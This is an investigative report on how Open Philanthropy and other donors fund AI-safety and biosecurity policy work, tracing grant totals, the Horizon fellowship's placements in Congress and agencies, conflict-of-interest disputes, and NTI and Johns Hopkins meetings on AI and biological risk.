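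The Chronicle of Philanthropy's total of $580 million for AI safety up to November 2025 is too low to include everything the funder had spent on AI safety and policy. The commitments for 2024 and 2025 in the same yearly figures add up to $519 million. That would leave only $61 million for all earlier years, when CSET alone received $93.9 million. The Chronicle probably used a narrower definition or an older count.

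The largest total comes from *The $43 Billion Machine*, by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group. It adds $5.9 billion that donors have "deployed" to $37.8 billion that they have pledged, and covers Anthropic's founders, investors and board members as well as the effective altruism donors. The pledges, about 86% of the total, depend largely on the future value of Anthropic shares and on what the founders decide to support, so an estimate of past spending on AI or biosecurity should exclude them.

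The $5.9 billion also covers giving outside those fields. It includes $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving, whose published totals for AI safety and biosecurity came to about $840 million by late 2025, or roughly $2 billion with the 2026 commitments. Even using the higher figure, close to half of the $3.9 billion must have gone to other causes, such as global health and farm animal welfare. The Bull Moose Project also reports over $611 million in political donations. If these are part of the $5.9 billion, at most $5.3 billion is left for grants.

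| Figure | Amount | Kind of money | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss-Blatt, 2025 | Over $1 billion | Grants | Existential risk from AI |
| Weiss-Blatt, October 2026 | About $2.9 billion | Grants, many probably not yet spent | AI-safety network |
| Bull Moose Project, "deployed" | $5.9 billion | Past grants, possibly political donations | All causes, wider group of donors |
| Bull Moose Project, political giving | Over $611 million | Political donations | Same group of donors |
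| Bull Moose Project, pledged | $37.8 billion | Pledges | Any cause the donors choose |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Over $1 billion | Projected commitments for the year | Technical AI safety, security, building the field |

Coefficient Giving's total across all causes will become an even poorer measure of its AI-safety funding over the next few years, because it includes billions of dollars for global health. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, the funder had directed about $7 billion since 2014 by September 2026 and expected to give $2 billion that year, half of it to global health charities that GiveWell recommends. In November it increased its commitment to those charities to $4.5 billion over three years, including $2 billion for malaria, according to Reid (2026), *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations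 for 2027–2028*.

Compilers can also count the same money twice. Part of what Coefficient Giving directs comes from donors other than Good Ventures. If a compiler lists those donors separately and also uses Coefficient Giving's full total, their money appears under both names. The same can happen with Lightcone Commons, or with a grant to the Future of Life Institute that the institute then passes on.

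### A small share of biosecurity, a large share of one part

Open Philanthropy's importance in biosecurity depends heavily on what it is compared with. A 2024 estimate, made under contract for Open Philanthropy, put all philanthropic spending on biosecurity at about $1 billion a year. The Wellcome Trust gave the most, at about $370 million, followed by the Gates Foundation ($330 million), CEPI ($180 million) and the Novo Nordisk Foundation ($110 million). Open Philanthropy gave about $30 million, or about 3% of the total, and ranked somewhere between fourth and eighth.

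The estimate is rough. Its author spent about 40 hours on it, searching for foundations by keyword, guessing a low and a high figure for each, and generally using the midpoint. The resulting range was $780 million to $1.6 billion, which the author thought was probably right to within a factor of two or three. The estimate also defined biosecurity broadly, and most of the money went to vaccines, disease surveillance, antibiotic resistance and research on how pathogens cause disease. However, its figure for Open Philanthropy matches the $30 million that the funder later reported for 2024.

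Governments spend far more on biosecurity than even the large foundations do. The United States spent about $24 billion on biosecurity in 2023, roughly 800 times Open Philanthropy's annual figure. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £300 million in public funding and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). That is more than Coefficient Giving lists for its biosecurity program over the program's whole history.

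But governments and medical foundations rarely pay think tanks to write about engineered pandemics that could end civilization. The same author agreed, without much confidence, that donors linked to effective altruism supply over 80% of philanthropic money specifically for catastrophic biological risks, which is the best available figure for this narrower field. These donors included Open Philanthropy, Effective Giving at about $10 million a year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund at $1.7 million and Founders Pledge at $1 million. Open Philanthropy gave about 70% of their combined total, so its share of the field would be at least 56% (0.8 times 0.7). The author gave no separate figure for policy work, but noted that the main policy institutions on these risks (NTI, the Johns Hopkins center and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense) had all received money from Open Philanthropy.

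The estimate is partly circular because it measured spending on catastrophic risks largely by adding up what donors from the effective altruism movement spent, and these donors use the term "global catastrophic biological risk" much more than others do. A Wellcome grant for a vaccine that would work against many viruses might do as much to prevent a catastrophe, but it counts as vaccine research. So the 80% figure is better evidence about who pays people to work specifically on catastrophes than about who protects the world from them. Who pays for that work is more relevant to the origins of a threat narrative.

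Funding for work on AI and biology was probably even more concentrated. The author struggled to find work explicitly on that subject without funding from effective altruism donors, usually Open Philanthropy, and gave RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience as examples. Total spending was probably between $1 million and $10 million a year, although some may have been hidden in AI-safety budgets. In a field this small, a single grant could support much of the published research. An expert who wanted to study AI and biological weapons full-time in 2023, outside government and the AI companies, had few sources of funding other than these donors. This is the strongest support for the influence theory in the funding figures, at least for influence over the choice of subject.

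Since then, Coefficient Giving has increased its biosecurity funding, committing $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in 2026 by the time it published its update on scaling. If the other foundations' spending has not changed, it now ranks ahead of Novo Nordisk and not far behind CEPI. New donors have also arrived from outside the movement. The Hewlett Foundation, which had given CSET a small grant, is paying $3.4 million for a study of whether AI models' scores on biology tests predict what people can do in a real laboratory, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*. That may be as much as all philanthropic donors together spent on the subject in a year a few years earlier.

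### The OpenAI Foundation

The newest large donor is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. It had made few grants after OpenAI moved its operations into a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. TNW's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* reports that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million the next year. In March 2026 the foundation announced that it would invest at least $1 billion over the following year in four areas: life sciences and curing diseases, jobs and the economy, "AI resilience", and community programs. Part of this money counts toward an earlier commitment of $25 billion to disease and AI resilience, which has no published end date.

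The resilience program includes biosecurity, child safety and the independent testing of AI models, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Foundation*. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the program. The Foundation has not said how much of the $1 billion will go to biosecurity. A tenth would be $100 million a year, more than Coefficient Giving committed in 2025.

The OpenAI Foundation's better-documented grants so far are for work other than AI-safety and biosecurity policy. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists 163 local nonprofits that will share $50 million.

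Jacob Trefethen, who runs the OpenAI Foundation's life sciences program, previously led a similar portfolio at Coefficient Giving (Fortune, 2026). His work at both has been on medical research and health, not biological weapons or AI policy, so the move does not by itself connect the two organizations' work on catastrophic risk. But the organizations have other contacts. The foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists Trefethen in its acknowledgments, and Alexander Berger has said that the two funders compare notes and work on many of the same issues, according to TNW.

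OpenAI may already be funding NTI, one of Open Philanthropy's main biosecurity grantees. In August 2026 the Slovak news site Teraz.sk reported in *OpenAI podporí výskum proti zneužitiu AI na výrobu biologických zbraní* (2026) that OpenAI would support research to prevent the use of AI to make biological weapons, and it listed NTI among the story's keywords. "OpenAI" could mean either the company or the Foundation. If NTI is a recipient, it now depends less on Coefficient Giving because it takes money from the maker of some of the AI models it wants governments to regulate.

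## Fellowships and moves between the funder, grantees and government

Besides supporting organizations, Open Philanthropy paid for individuals to learn policy work and then do it, some of them in Congress and federal agencies. Several people have also moved between the funder, its grantees and the government. These arrangements differ considerably, mainly in who pays a person's salary and who decides what that person works on, but critics tend to treat them all as one channel of influence.

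### From Open Philanthropy's fellowship to Horizon

In January 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the first class of its Technology Policy Fellowship, and categorized the grant under both AI and biosecurity. The fellowship promised training, mentorship and a full-time placement "related to AI or biosecurity policy". The money, about $191,000 per fellow, was split between the 15 fellows, their host organizations and the cost of running the program.

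Each fellow in the program covered either AI or biosecurity, not both. In its biographies of the class, Open Philanthropy labeled ten people as AI fellows and five as biosecurity fellows.

| | Think tanks | Executive branch | Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 7 (two each at Brookings and Carnegie, one each at CSET, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, and the Center for Democracy and Technology) | 1 (Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) | 2 (Senator Martin Heinrich, a Senate Commerce subcommittee) |
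| Biosecurity | 3 (two at Johns Hopkins, one at NTI) | 2 (Defense, Health and Human Services) | 0 |

Four of the 15 fellows went to Johns Hopkins, NTI or CSET, which Open Philanthropy was already supporting. Hosting a fellow gives a think tank a researcher at little cost, so the fellowship was in effect a small extra grant to these hosts. Shayna Korol, a former health journalist who was the fellow at NTI, later wrote a paper with Jaime Yassif on catastrophic biological risks.

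Some fellows already belonged to the funder's circle. Jassi Pannu, a doctor who went to Johns Hopkins, was in the center's own leadership program and held a fellowship at the Council on Strategic Risks. Pannu had also consulted for the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense and worked at Google AI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Other fellows had no obvious connection to the funder. Max Katz came from the chipmaker Nvidia. Michael Yang had studied algorithmic fairness and joined a project on equity in civic technology. Critics accuse this funder of neglecting that kind of present-day harm, so Yang's selection suggests the program was meant to do more than spread worry about catastrophes.

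Remco Zwetsloot, the political scientist who ran the fellowship, had worked at OpenAI as a contractor for a few months before joining the team that launched CSET. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot traced the idea for the fellowship to CSET, where it was risky to hire people who understood the technology but had no policy experience. Zwetsloot knew Open Philanthropy because it was CSET's main funder. Zwetsloot had no nonprofit to run the project from, so Open Philanthropy agreed to house it for a trial cycle. Open Philanthropy then gave launch grants to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a new organization that took over the fellowship.

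Zwetsloot said he ran the project independently of Open Philanthropy even in its first year. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, told Politico that the funder had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows.

Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile compiled from tax filings, lists $30.1 million from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million, or 39%. Another $7.5 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and $6.5 million through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, both of which sponsor donor-advised funds. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation also pays some of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends, and it made its gift in 2022, when Open Philanthropy was helping to launch Horizon.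 If that gift was the launch money, Open Philanthropy's share was about 61%. The share would be 86% if the National Philanthropic Trust's money also came from Open Philanthropy, but the profile contains no evidence that it did.

Horizon has other donors, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation, and its policy is to refuse money from anyone who appears to want specific policy outcomes. It spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit, and at that rate the gifts from Good Ventures and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation would have covered almost seven years. Horizon has since grown and must be spending more, but at the time it had enough money to risk displeasing its main donor.

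### Selection, training and placement

Horizon recruits fellows through a public call for applications. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces the call for the 2027 class, which had a deadline of August 30, 2026. Applicants answer written questions, go through interviews and reference checks, and do a short paid work test. They apply for placements in the executive branch, Congress or a think tank, but junior fellows can go only to think tanks. Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November.

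Training runs part-time and remotely from January to March, so fellows can keep their jobs. They learn how the federal government works and how to write memos and analyze policy, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting dozens of experts. In April and May each fellow decides which offices to approach. Horizon introduces fellows to offices, comments on their applications and helps them prepare for interviews, but the offices decide whom to take. Most fellows get several offers, and nearly all find a place. Junior fellows stay for six months and the others for a year, with the possibility of a second term.

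Horizon pays salaries of $78,000 to junior fellows, $130,000 to fellows and at least $190,000 to the new grade of senior fellows, plus $17,000 in place of benefits. The host supervises and directs all of the work. A Senate office therefore gets a full-time specialist without paying a salary.

Pay has risen since 2023, when most fellows earned $105,000. Zwetsloot said then that Horizon should not pay so much that it attracted people who would refuse a government salary afterwards. Horizon seems to have set that worry aside for a second program, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places people in the executive branch to work on AI security. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists pay of $170,000 to $200,000 or more for experienced people and at least $250,000 for the most senior. Biosecurity is one of the qualifying kinds of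 experience.

Horizon has the most control at the start, when it decides who becomes a fellow, what fellows learn and whom they first meet in Washington. It has less say over where they end up and, if hosts supervise them as described, almost none over their daily work. Any tilt toward the funder's views would therefore most likely come from selection, and could arise even if Horizon never asked applicants about their beliefs. The effective altruism movement's website advertised the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under both AI safety and biosecurity, so people who already care about those risks are more likely to hear of it and apply.

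University career offices also advertise the program, and many fellows find it through ordinary channels. Georgetown University's *Alumni Profiles* describes Brian O'Neil, a graduate of its program on biological threats who had worked at biotech startups and applied for the fellowship because an adjunct professor recommended it. O'Neil's first placement was at the Council on Strategic Risks, an Open Philanthropy grantee, and the next was to be in the executive branch.

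### Where the fellows worked

By October 2023, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's chief partners on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity, Politico reported. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license developers of advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, on the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, and at RAND and CSET. At least two attended the closed Senate forum on AI that September.

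The program had wide reach for one in its second year, but placing a fellow in a senator's office does not show that the fellow changed a bill. Young's spokesperson said the office's biosecurity fellow had "limited involvement" in AI policy and mostly helped with the senator's work on a national commission on biotechnology. The Commerce Committee's AI fellow, whom the committee later hired, had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act. Heinrich's office said that senior aides always supervised its fellow, and Blumenthal's would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan. All of these offices had reason to play down a fellow's role. Open Philanthropy had told applicants that the work would include "drafting legislation", and an office short of technical staff would have good reason to use a specialist for that.

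Two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It also described a fellow whose work combined AI and biosecurity, a data scientist at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls within the Commerce Department. The fellow studied "export controls and their ability to mitigate converged AI and bio risks" and then received an offer to continue in government. A donor-supported fellow therefore worked on the AI-bio threat narrative inside a regulatory agency, but the case does not show who suggested the topic.

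Most of the Examiner's other evidence concerned computer chips and China. Senator Jim Banks, for example, hosted a fellow before he introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. His office did not reply when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

Horizon had more than 85 fellows and alumni, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, and more than 100 a year later. Horizon says over 90% of its alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in policy or government. An earlier figure, in Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, was 100%. A year or two of donor-funded salary therefore usually leads to a job that someone else pays for. Many of these people already wanted such a job and might have found one anyway, so the percentages overstate the fellowship's effect.

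### The dispute over conflicts of interest

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests. He said they also should not draft laws or brief lawmakers on subjects where their funder stands to gain. He accused the AI industry of "inserting its staffers into Congress". David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected to the use of an intermediary. He wanted full disclosure and asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a supposedly independent foundation.

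Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship does not pursue policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, or direct fellows to particular offices. Levine called it "misguided" to think the funder or its grantees were acting for financial gain.

An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 makes the reply about screening harder to accept in full. In it, the funder welcomed applicants who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks" and had a similar concern for how technology will affect the distant future. Applicants could reasonably take this as a hint about what to write. But Open Philanthropy also said there that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect fellows to share any particular worldview. Interest in catastrophic risk also does not imply a belief that the risk is high, since a person can study engineered pandemics for years and conclude that they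 are unlikely. The sentence no longer appeared on Horizon's website by October 2023.

The record since then mostly supports Horizon on this point. A person close to the institute told the Washington Examiner that fellows hold a wide range of views on effective altruism and export controls, and some have published essays against heavy regulation or apocalyptic arguments about AI. Horizon has also placed people at the conservative Heritage Foundation.

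None of this addresses Stretton's objection, because his rule depends on the donor's interests, not the fellow's beliefs. A fellow who thought Open Philanthropy was wrong about AI would still break the rule by drafting an AI bill. Stretton's remark about the AI industry rests on the donors' financial ties to AI companies, but the rule would apply without those ties, since Open Philanthropy openly wanted governments to address catastrophic risks from AI. Skaggs's demand is easier to satisfy. Open Philanthropy had published the cost of the first class and the name and host of every fellow in it. To meet the demand fully, Horizon would also have to disclose how much of its money comes from Open Philanthropy.

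Zwetsloot and Levine defended Horizon by pointing to older fellowships. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) places scientists and engineers in federal agencies and congressional offices for a year, including in biosecurity, according to the Hertz Foundation's guide to such programs. Joseph Keller, one of Horizon's 2022 fellows, had already held an AAAS fellowship at the National Science Foundation. TechCongress places technologists only in Congress. Its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that it had placed 130 by December 2025, of whom 35 had become congressional staffers. That rate of 27% is far below Horizon's 90%, but Horizon counts any full-time job in policy or government, so the two rates are weak evidence of which program works better.

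These precedents show that Congress has accepted outside specialists for years and finds them useful. They are a weaker defense against Stretton, who objects to a donor with a stake in the bills, because a practice's long history does not settle whether such a donor should take part in it. The older programs are also no longer entirely separate from Horizon. The nonprofit database Cause IQ lists grants from Horizon of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS, along with $543,982 to the Federation of American Scientists for fellowships. Money from Horizon's donors may therefore have reached the programs Horizon is compared with, although the amounts are modest.

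Supporters and critics agree that offices take these fellows because the offices have too few staff who understand the technology. Zwetsloot has said he hopes such programs will one day be unnecessary.

### Training at Johns Hopkins

Open Philanthropy had been paying for biosecurity training for more than five years before its technology fellowship began. In October 2016 it recommended $2,744,000 over three years for the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative at the Johns Hopkins center. The initiative arranges for people who work in the field or want to enter it to meet senior experts and one another. It took about 28 fellows a year at that time, at a cost of at most $33,000 each, because part of the grant paid for alumni activities. The program is part-time and does not place fellows in government offices.

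The Defense Department had paid for the initiative's first five years and was not planning to renew, for reasons that Open Philanthropy understood to be unrelated to the program's quality. Because Open Philanthropy rescued a program the government had supported, the initiative is hard to describe as a donor's invention. Open Philanthropy still had its own aims. It thought a shortage of experts would limit how fast it could expand the field, and it hoped the program would eventually help better-qualified people get senior biosecurity posts in government.

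The 2019 grant to the center also supported the initiative, and several other grants paid for degrees and early careers.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | $127,600 | Biosecurity fellowship at a synthetic biology meeting |
| Feb. 2020 | $1,860,000 | Four PhD students for four years each, four master's students for a year each, faculty time and an administrator |
| After Feb. 2020 | $3,908,161 | Doctoral program and scholarships, over three years |
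| May 2023 | $381,220 | Health Security Scholars, for early-career policy work |
| 2024 | $86,981 | Health Security Scholars |

These figures come from Open Philanthropy's pages on the synthetic biology meeting, the first degree grant, the later doctoral grant and the scholars program in 2023 and 2024. With the 2016 grant, they total about $9.1 million for training, not counting whatever share of the 2019 grant the initiative received. They also raise the center's known Open Philanthropy funding from $48.5 million to about $55.3 million.

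The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security publishes fellows' employers when it admits them. Its *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity* (2025) lists the 25 people chosen from more than 270 applicants for 2026. Five worked for US government bodies, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the State Department and a national commission on biotechnology. Four more worked for the British government or the European Commission. Another five came from organizations that Open Philanthropy had funded (RAND, SecureBio, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Johns Hopkins center), and one came from GovAI, a research center on AI governance. The center's 2023 announcement of the same title includes an employee of the Homeland Security office for countering weapons of mass destruction.

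These lists show whom the center selects, not what jobs the program led them to. An official who joins the initiative from the State Department already had that job. The center says its more than 330 alumni come from government, defense, industry, medicine and several other fields, but this does not show how many changed jobs because of the program.

The program may matter more for the people fellows meet than for the jobs they get. A disease scientist from a federal agency spends a year meeting people from RAND and GovAI, and views about AI and biology could easily spread through these contacts without any donor asking for it. The same scientist also meets people from the World Health Organization, a vaccine partnership and a Pakistani medical university, who may have quite different priorities.

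### IPA assignments and who pays for them

An established expert can enter government more directly through an assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970. A federal agency borrows someone from a university or nonprofit for a post that needs special skills, and the person remains an employee of the lending institution. That institution typically continues to pay the salary and benefits, but the government may reimburse it, so knowing that someone held an IPA assignment is not enough to establish who paid for it.

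Ben Buchanan was directing CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity when Matheny, by then in the White House, recruited him to work on the Biden administration's AI policy. Georgetown University continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it at the end of each month, according to documents that the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act and described in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

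Taxpayers therefore paid for Buchanan's work in the White House. At most, Georgetown lent the government a month of his salary at a time. Open Philanthropy had helped to pay for his earlier position at CSET, since it supplied almost all of the center's money, but that is a much weaker connection than paying a federal official. Horizon, by contrast, pays its fellows' salaries while they work in government, and both Politico and the Examiner cite the same act as permitting this. Critics of private salaries for public work therefore have a real case against Horizon's model but little basis for objecting to Buchanan's assignment.

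Senator Ted Cruz argued more broadly, in letters to federal agencies in 2024, that such assignments raised "reasonable concerns" that AI fellows were shaping policy for their organizations' funders. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had complied with all legal and ethics rules and answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He added that President Trump had also used the act to hire AI experts. The Examiner acknowledged that donors often choose people who already agree with them. Buchanan's best-known work in the White House was on restricting exports of advanced chips to China, so his case has little to do with biological weapons.

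### Matheny, Alstott and Yassif

Matheny connects more of these institutions than anyone else. He was the founding director, from 2019, of CSET, a think tank with one main donor, and held senior White House posts on technology and national security from March 2021 to June 2022. He then became chief executive of RAND, another large grantee, and still held that post in April 2026. He also sat for a time on the advisory board of Horizon, which runs the main fellowship, and in 2023 joined the trust that helps govern the AI company Anthropic. Two of Horizon's leaders, Zwetsloot and its senior director for programs, had worked at CSET, and both CSET and RAND have hosted Horizon's fellows.

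Open Philanthropy funded RAND after Matheny moved there. It had also renewed its support for CSET in August 2021, five months after he left for the White House, so it seems to have valued CSET itself as well as Matheny.

Jeff Alstott worked alongside Matheny in the Biden White House and by April 2023 was a senior information scientist at RAND. That September he testified to a Senate subcommittee about catastrophic risks from AI, especially biological ones. Colleagues often follow a boss they respect to a new employer, so the move could have happened without a shared donor. Even so, two people who had worked on technology policy in the White House were soon recommending policy from an organization that Open Philanthropy supported.

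Yassif moved mostly between the funder and its grantees. She went through the Johns Hopkins leadership program in 2012 and later became Open Philanthropy's program officer for biosecurity. In 2016 the funder based its good opinion of the Johns Hopkins program partly on hers, and it disclosed on its grant page that she was an alumna. She was also the investigator for the 2018 fellowship grant to the center. NTI received its first $6 million grant for biosecurity while she was the program officer, and she joined NTI in late 2018.

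A program officer who might one day want a job at a grantee has a reason to be generous to it. Nothing in these grants shows that Yassif was, and in a field this small almost any qualified officer would have had friends at the leading organizations. Her moves also came well before chatbots made AI a pressing subject in biosecurity. When she helped write NTI's 2023 report on AI and the life sciences, she had worked in biosecurity for at least eleven years, only some of them at Open Philanthropy. She had also advised the funder on which biosecurity groups to fund, so some of the agreement between them may have begun with her and the field she came from.

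## Meetings and joint statements on AI and biology

NTI's 2023 report on AI and the life sciences drew on interviews and a workshop, and its first recommendation was a regular international forum. Over the next three years NTI, the Johns Hopkins center and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) brought biologists, AI companies and government officials together several times. The hosts usually published a text afterwards but rarely named the funders.

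| Date | Event | Host | Funder named | Participants | Resulting text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug. 2023 | Online workshop, after interviews | NTI | Fidelity Charitable | More than 30 interviewees, other experts | Report, October 2023 |
| Nov. 29, 2023 | Meeting in Washington | Johns Hopkins | None | 51 | The center's own recommendations |
| Apr. 10–11, 2024 | First AI-Bio Forum, online | NTI | None | More than 25 | Three agreed aims |
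| Oct. 29, 2024 | Bio Funders Forum | NTI, CEPI | None | Life science funders, nonprofits | No joint text |
| June 2025 | Roundtable on AI and biology | FAS | Future of Life Institute is partner, sum unknown | Academics, industry, officials | Findings and policy options, January 2026 |
| Mid-2025 | Expert statement | NTI | None | 43 signatories | Statement on biosecurity risks |
| Aug. 2026 | Working group on model evaluations | NTI, Concordia AI | None | Names unpublished | Research agenda and reporting template planned |

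### NTI's report and the doubts in it

Carter and colleagues interviewed more than 30 people and then discussed their preliminary findings at the workshop. They name 27 participants. About half worked at universities, research institutes or biotechnology companies, and four worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. At least six had a known connection to Open Philanthropy funding: Jason Matheny and Sella Nevo of RAND, Lynda Stuart of the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design, one person each from Johns Hopkins and the Council on Strategic Risks, and Jonas Sandbrink.

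Such connections were more common among the report's five authors. Jaime Yassif had managed about $40 million in grants at Open Philanthropy, Sabrina Chwalek had been a research assistant at the Horizon Institute, and Christopher Isaac had gone through the Johns Hopkins leadership program. The authors wrote the recommendations alone and did not seek consensus among the experts, so the listed participants did not necessarily support them.

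The experts disagreed about much of the AI-bio threat narrative. Nearly all of them thought a malicious person could use a chatbot to learn how to cause harm with a pathogen or toxin, but some thought the chatbot would add very little to an ordinary web search. They also disagreed about how much laboratory skill a chatbot could teach and how much an attacker would need.

Some experts expected design tools to eventually produce agents worse than any in nature. Others doubted this, because a pathogen's behavior depends on many interacting genes and on the people it infects. Scientists had the COVID-19 virus's genome early in the pandemic but could not predict from it how the virus would spread. Even for single proteins, experts considered a design tool successful if 20 to 50 percent of its designs met their criteria.

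Carter and colleagues accepted that a novice with a chatbot would still lack money, infrastructure, materials and practical skill, but they called for urgent action because AI was advancing quickly and unpredictably. That is a reasonable case for precaution, but it makes the report better evidence that experts thought the risk deserved preparation than that they thought it was large.

Many of the experts also doubted that limits on computing power would help much, since people can train many design tools, and adapt large chatbots, on modest machines. Many were skeptical about restricting data that is already widely available online. The authors therefore treated both ideas as subjects for research. They did not recommend licensing AI developers, although experts had suggested it as a form of oversight. A few experts warned that mandatory safeguards could benefit the largest AI companies commercially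 while burdening academics and small firms.

Besides the forum, the authors recommended faster-moving national governance, wide use of existing safeguards such as testing models before release, research on new ones, tighter checks on DNA orders and customers, and AI tools for pandemic preparedness. NTI released the report in London alongside the British government's AI Safety Summit, according to its *Report Recommends New Governance Approaches and Technical Safeguards*. President Biden issued his executive order on AI the same day, October 30, 2023. The order came too early to draw on the published report, but Greg McKelvey, a White House biosecurity official, was among the participants.

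Other organizations soon used NTI's recommendations. The Global Health Security Agenda is a partnership of governments and other bodies. A group within it issued the *Statement on Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), which urged governments, industry and scientists to carry out several of the recommendations and praised Biden's order.

### The Johns Hopkins meeting

A month after NTI's report, 51 people met for five hours at a Washington hotel to discuss what the law should require of AI developers. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Advancing Governance Models for Frontier for AIxBio* (2023) lists 19 US officials, four British officials and nine employees of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the attendees. Another 12 attendees worked for organizations that Open Philanthropy funded: seven at the center itself, four at RAND and one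 at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The center named no funder for the meeting, but Open Philanthropy's $10 million grant to the center that year may have paid for some of its staff's time.

Officials and company employees outnumbered the grantees' staff by 32 to 12, but the center set the agenda. The main question was which new legal requirements were needed beyond Biden's order, a wording that implied some were needed. Two of the discussion topics were more open: what requirements or forms of liability, "if any," should be added.

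The center described the resulting recommendations as its own views, not a consensus. It wanted the government to forbid the release of highly capable models until evaluators had tested them for "substantial pandemic risks" and developers had addressed any that were found. Some of the evaluators would have to be independent of the developer. Congress would give agencies the power to enforce this and would set a legal standard of care. Companies would be liable for harm if they fell below that standard and would have some protection if they met it.

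These are strong measures for a risk that the center called "nascent". It conceded that nobody yet knew how much AI models would lower the barriers to making biological weapons, and it wanted the government to keep studying this. Its proposals were fairly narrow, focusing on pathogens that could start a pandemic and mostly leaving out design tools.

The center cited five works to support its concern about improving models, including NTI's month-old report and a work from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. One grantee was therefore relying partly on another's work, as tends to happen in any small field.

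### From a proposal to a forum

NTI acted quickly on its first recommendation, holding a planning meeting in January 2024 and the first full meeting in April (NTI, 2024). Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several multilateral institutions sent representatives, and NTI also lists experts from China, India, Nigeria, Britain and the United States. Participants supported three aims: a shared understanding of the risks, a research agenda, and national and global rules. In June, more than 25 experts met in Cambridge, England, to discuss the research agenda and a plan for the forum, working from papers NTI had supplied.

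NTI proposed the forum, invited its members and wrote the drafts they discussed, so broad support was to be expected. NTI's influence on the forum's conclusions is much better documented than any donor's.

NTI said in *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals* that it wanted the forum to become independent within two to three years, with money from philanthropies or governments and protection from "undue influence of any one organization or government". It thought countries were unlikely to agree on a new United Nations body for AI.

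Two working groups with more than 50 participants in total met that autumn. In an article for NTI, Teran wrote that one group discussed recording how people use biological design tools, so that companies receiving DNA orders could better judge a customer's intentions. The other group wanted standard ways to evaluate AI models, including third-party evaluations.

OpenAI has since given NTI a grant to help experts share information about AI-related biological threats across borders, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research*. OpenAI committed $1 million to 14 recipients, an average of about $71,000 each, and offered each up to $1 million in credits for using its models. NTI's share is unknown, but if it was near the average, the cash was far less than the $2.6 million a year that Open Philanthropy's 2023 grant provided.

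In August 2026 NTI and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI-safety organization, announced a working group on evaluations, with technical advice from SecureBio. The group's members test AI models in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. Their results for the same model can appear to conflict because they test it differently. For example, an evaluator may set a model's reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max" without reporting the setting.

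The group's founding document, NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), distinguishes tests of what a model can do, tests of its safeguards, and studies of uplift, and states that none of these "directly measure biological risk". A low score is reassuring only if the test could have detected the ability and the evaluators elicited the model's best performance. A high score on a knowledge test may mean little if an attacker still lacks materials or laboratory skill. These limitations are a problem for the 2023 Johns Hopkins proposal to make a model's release depend on such tests.

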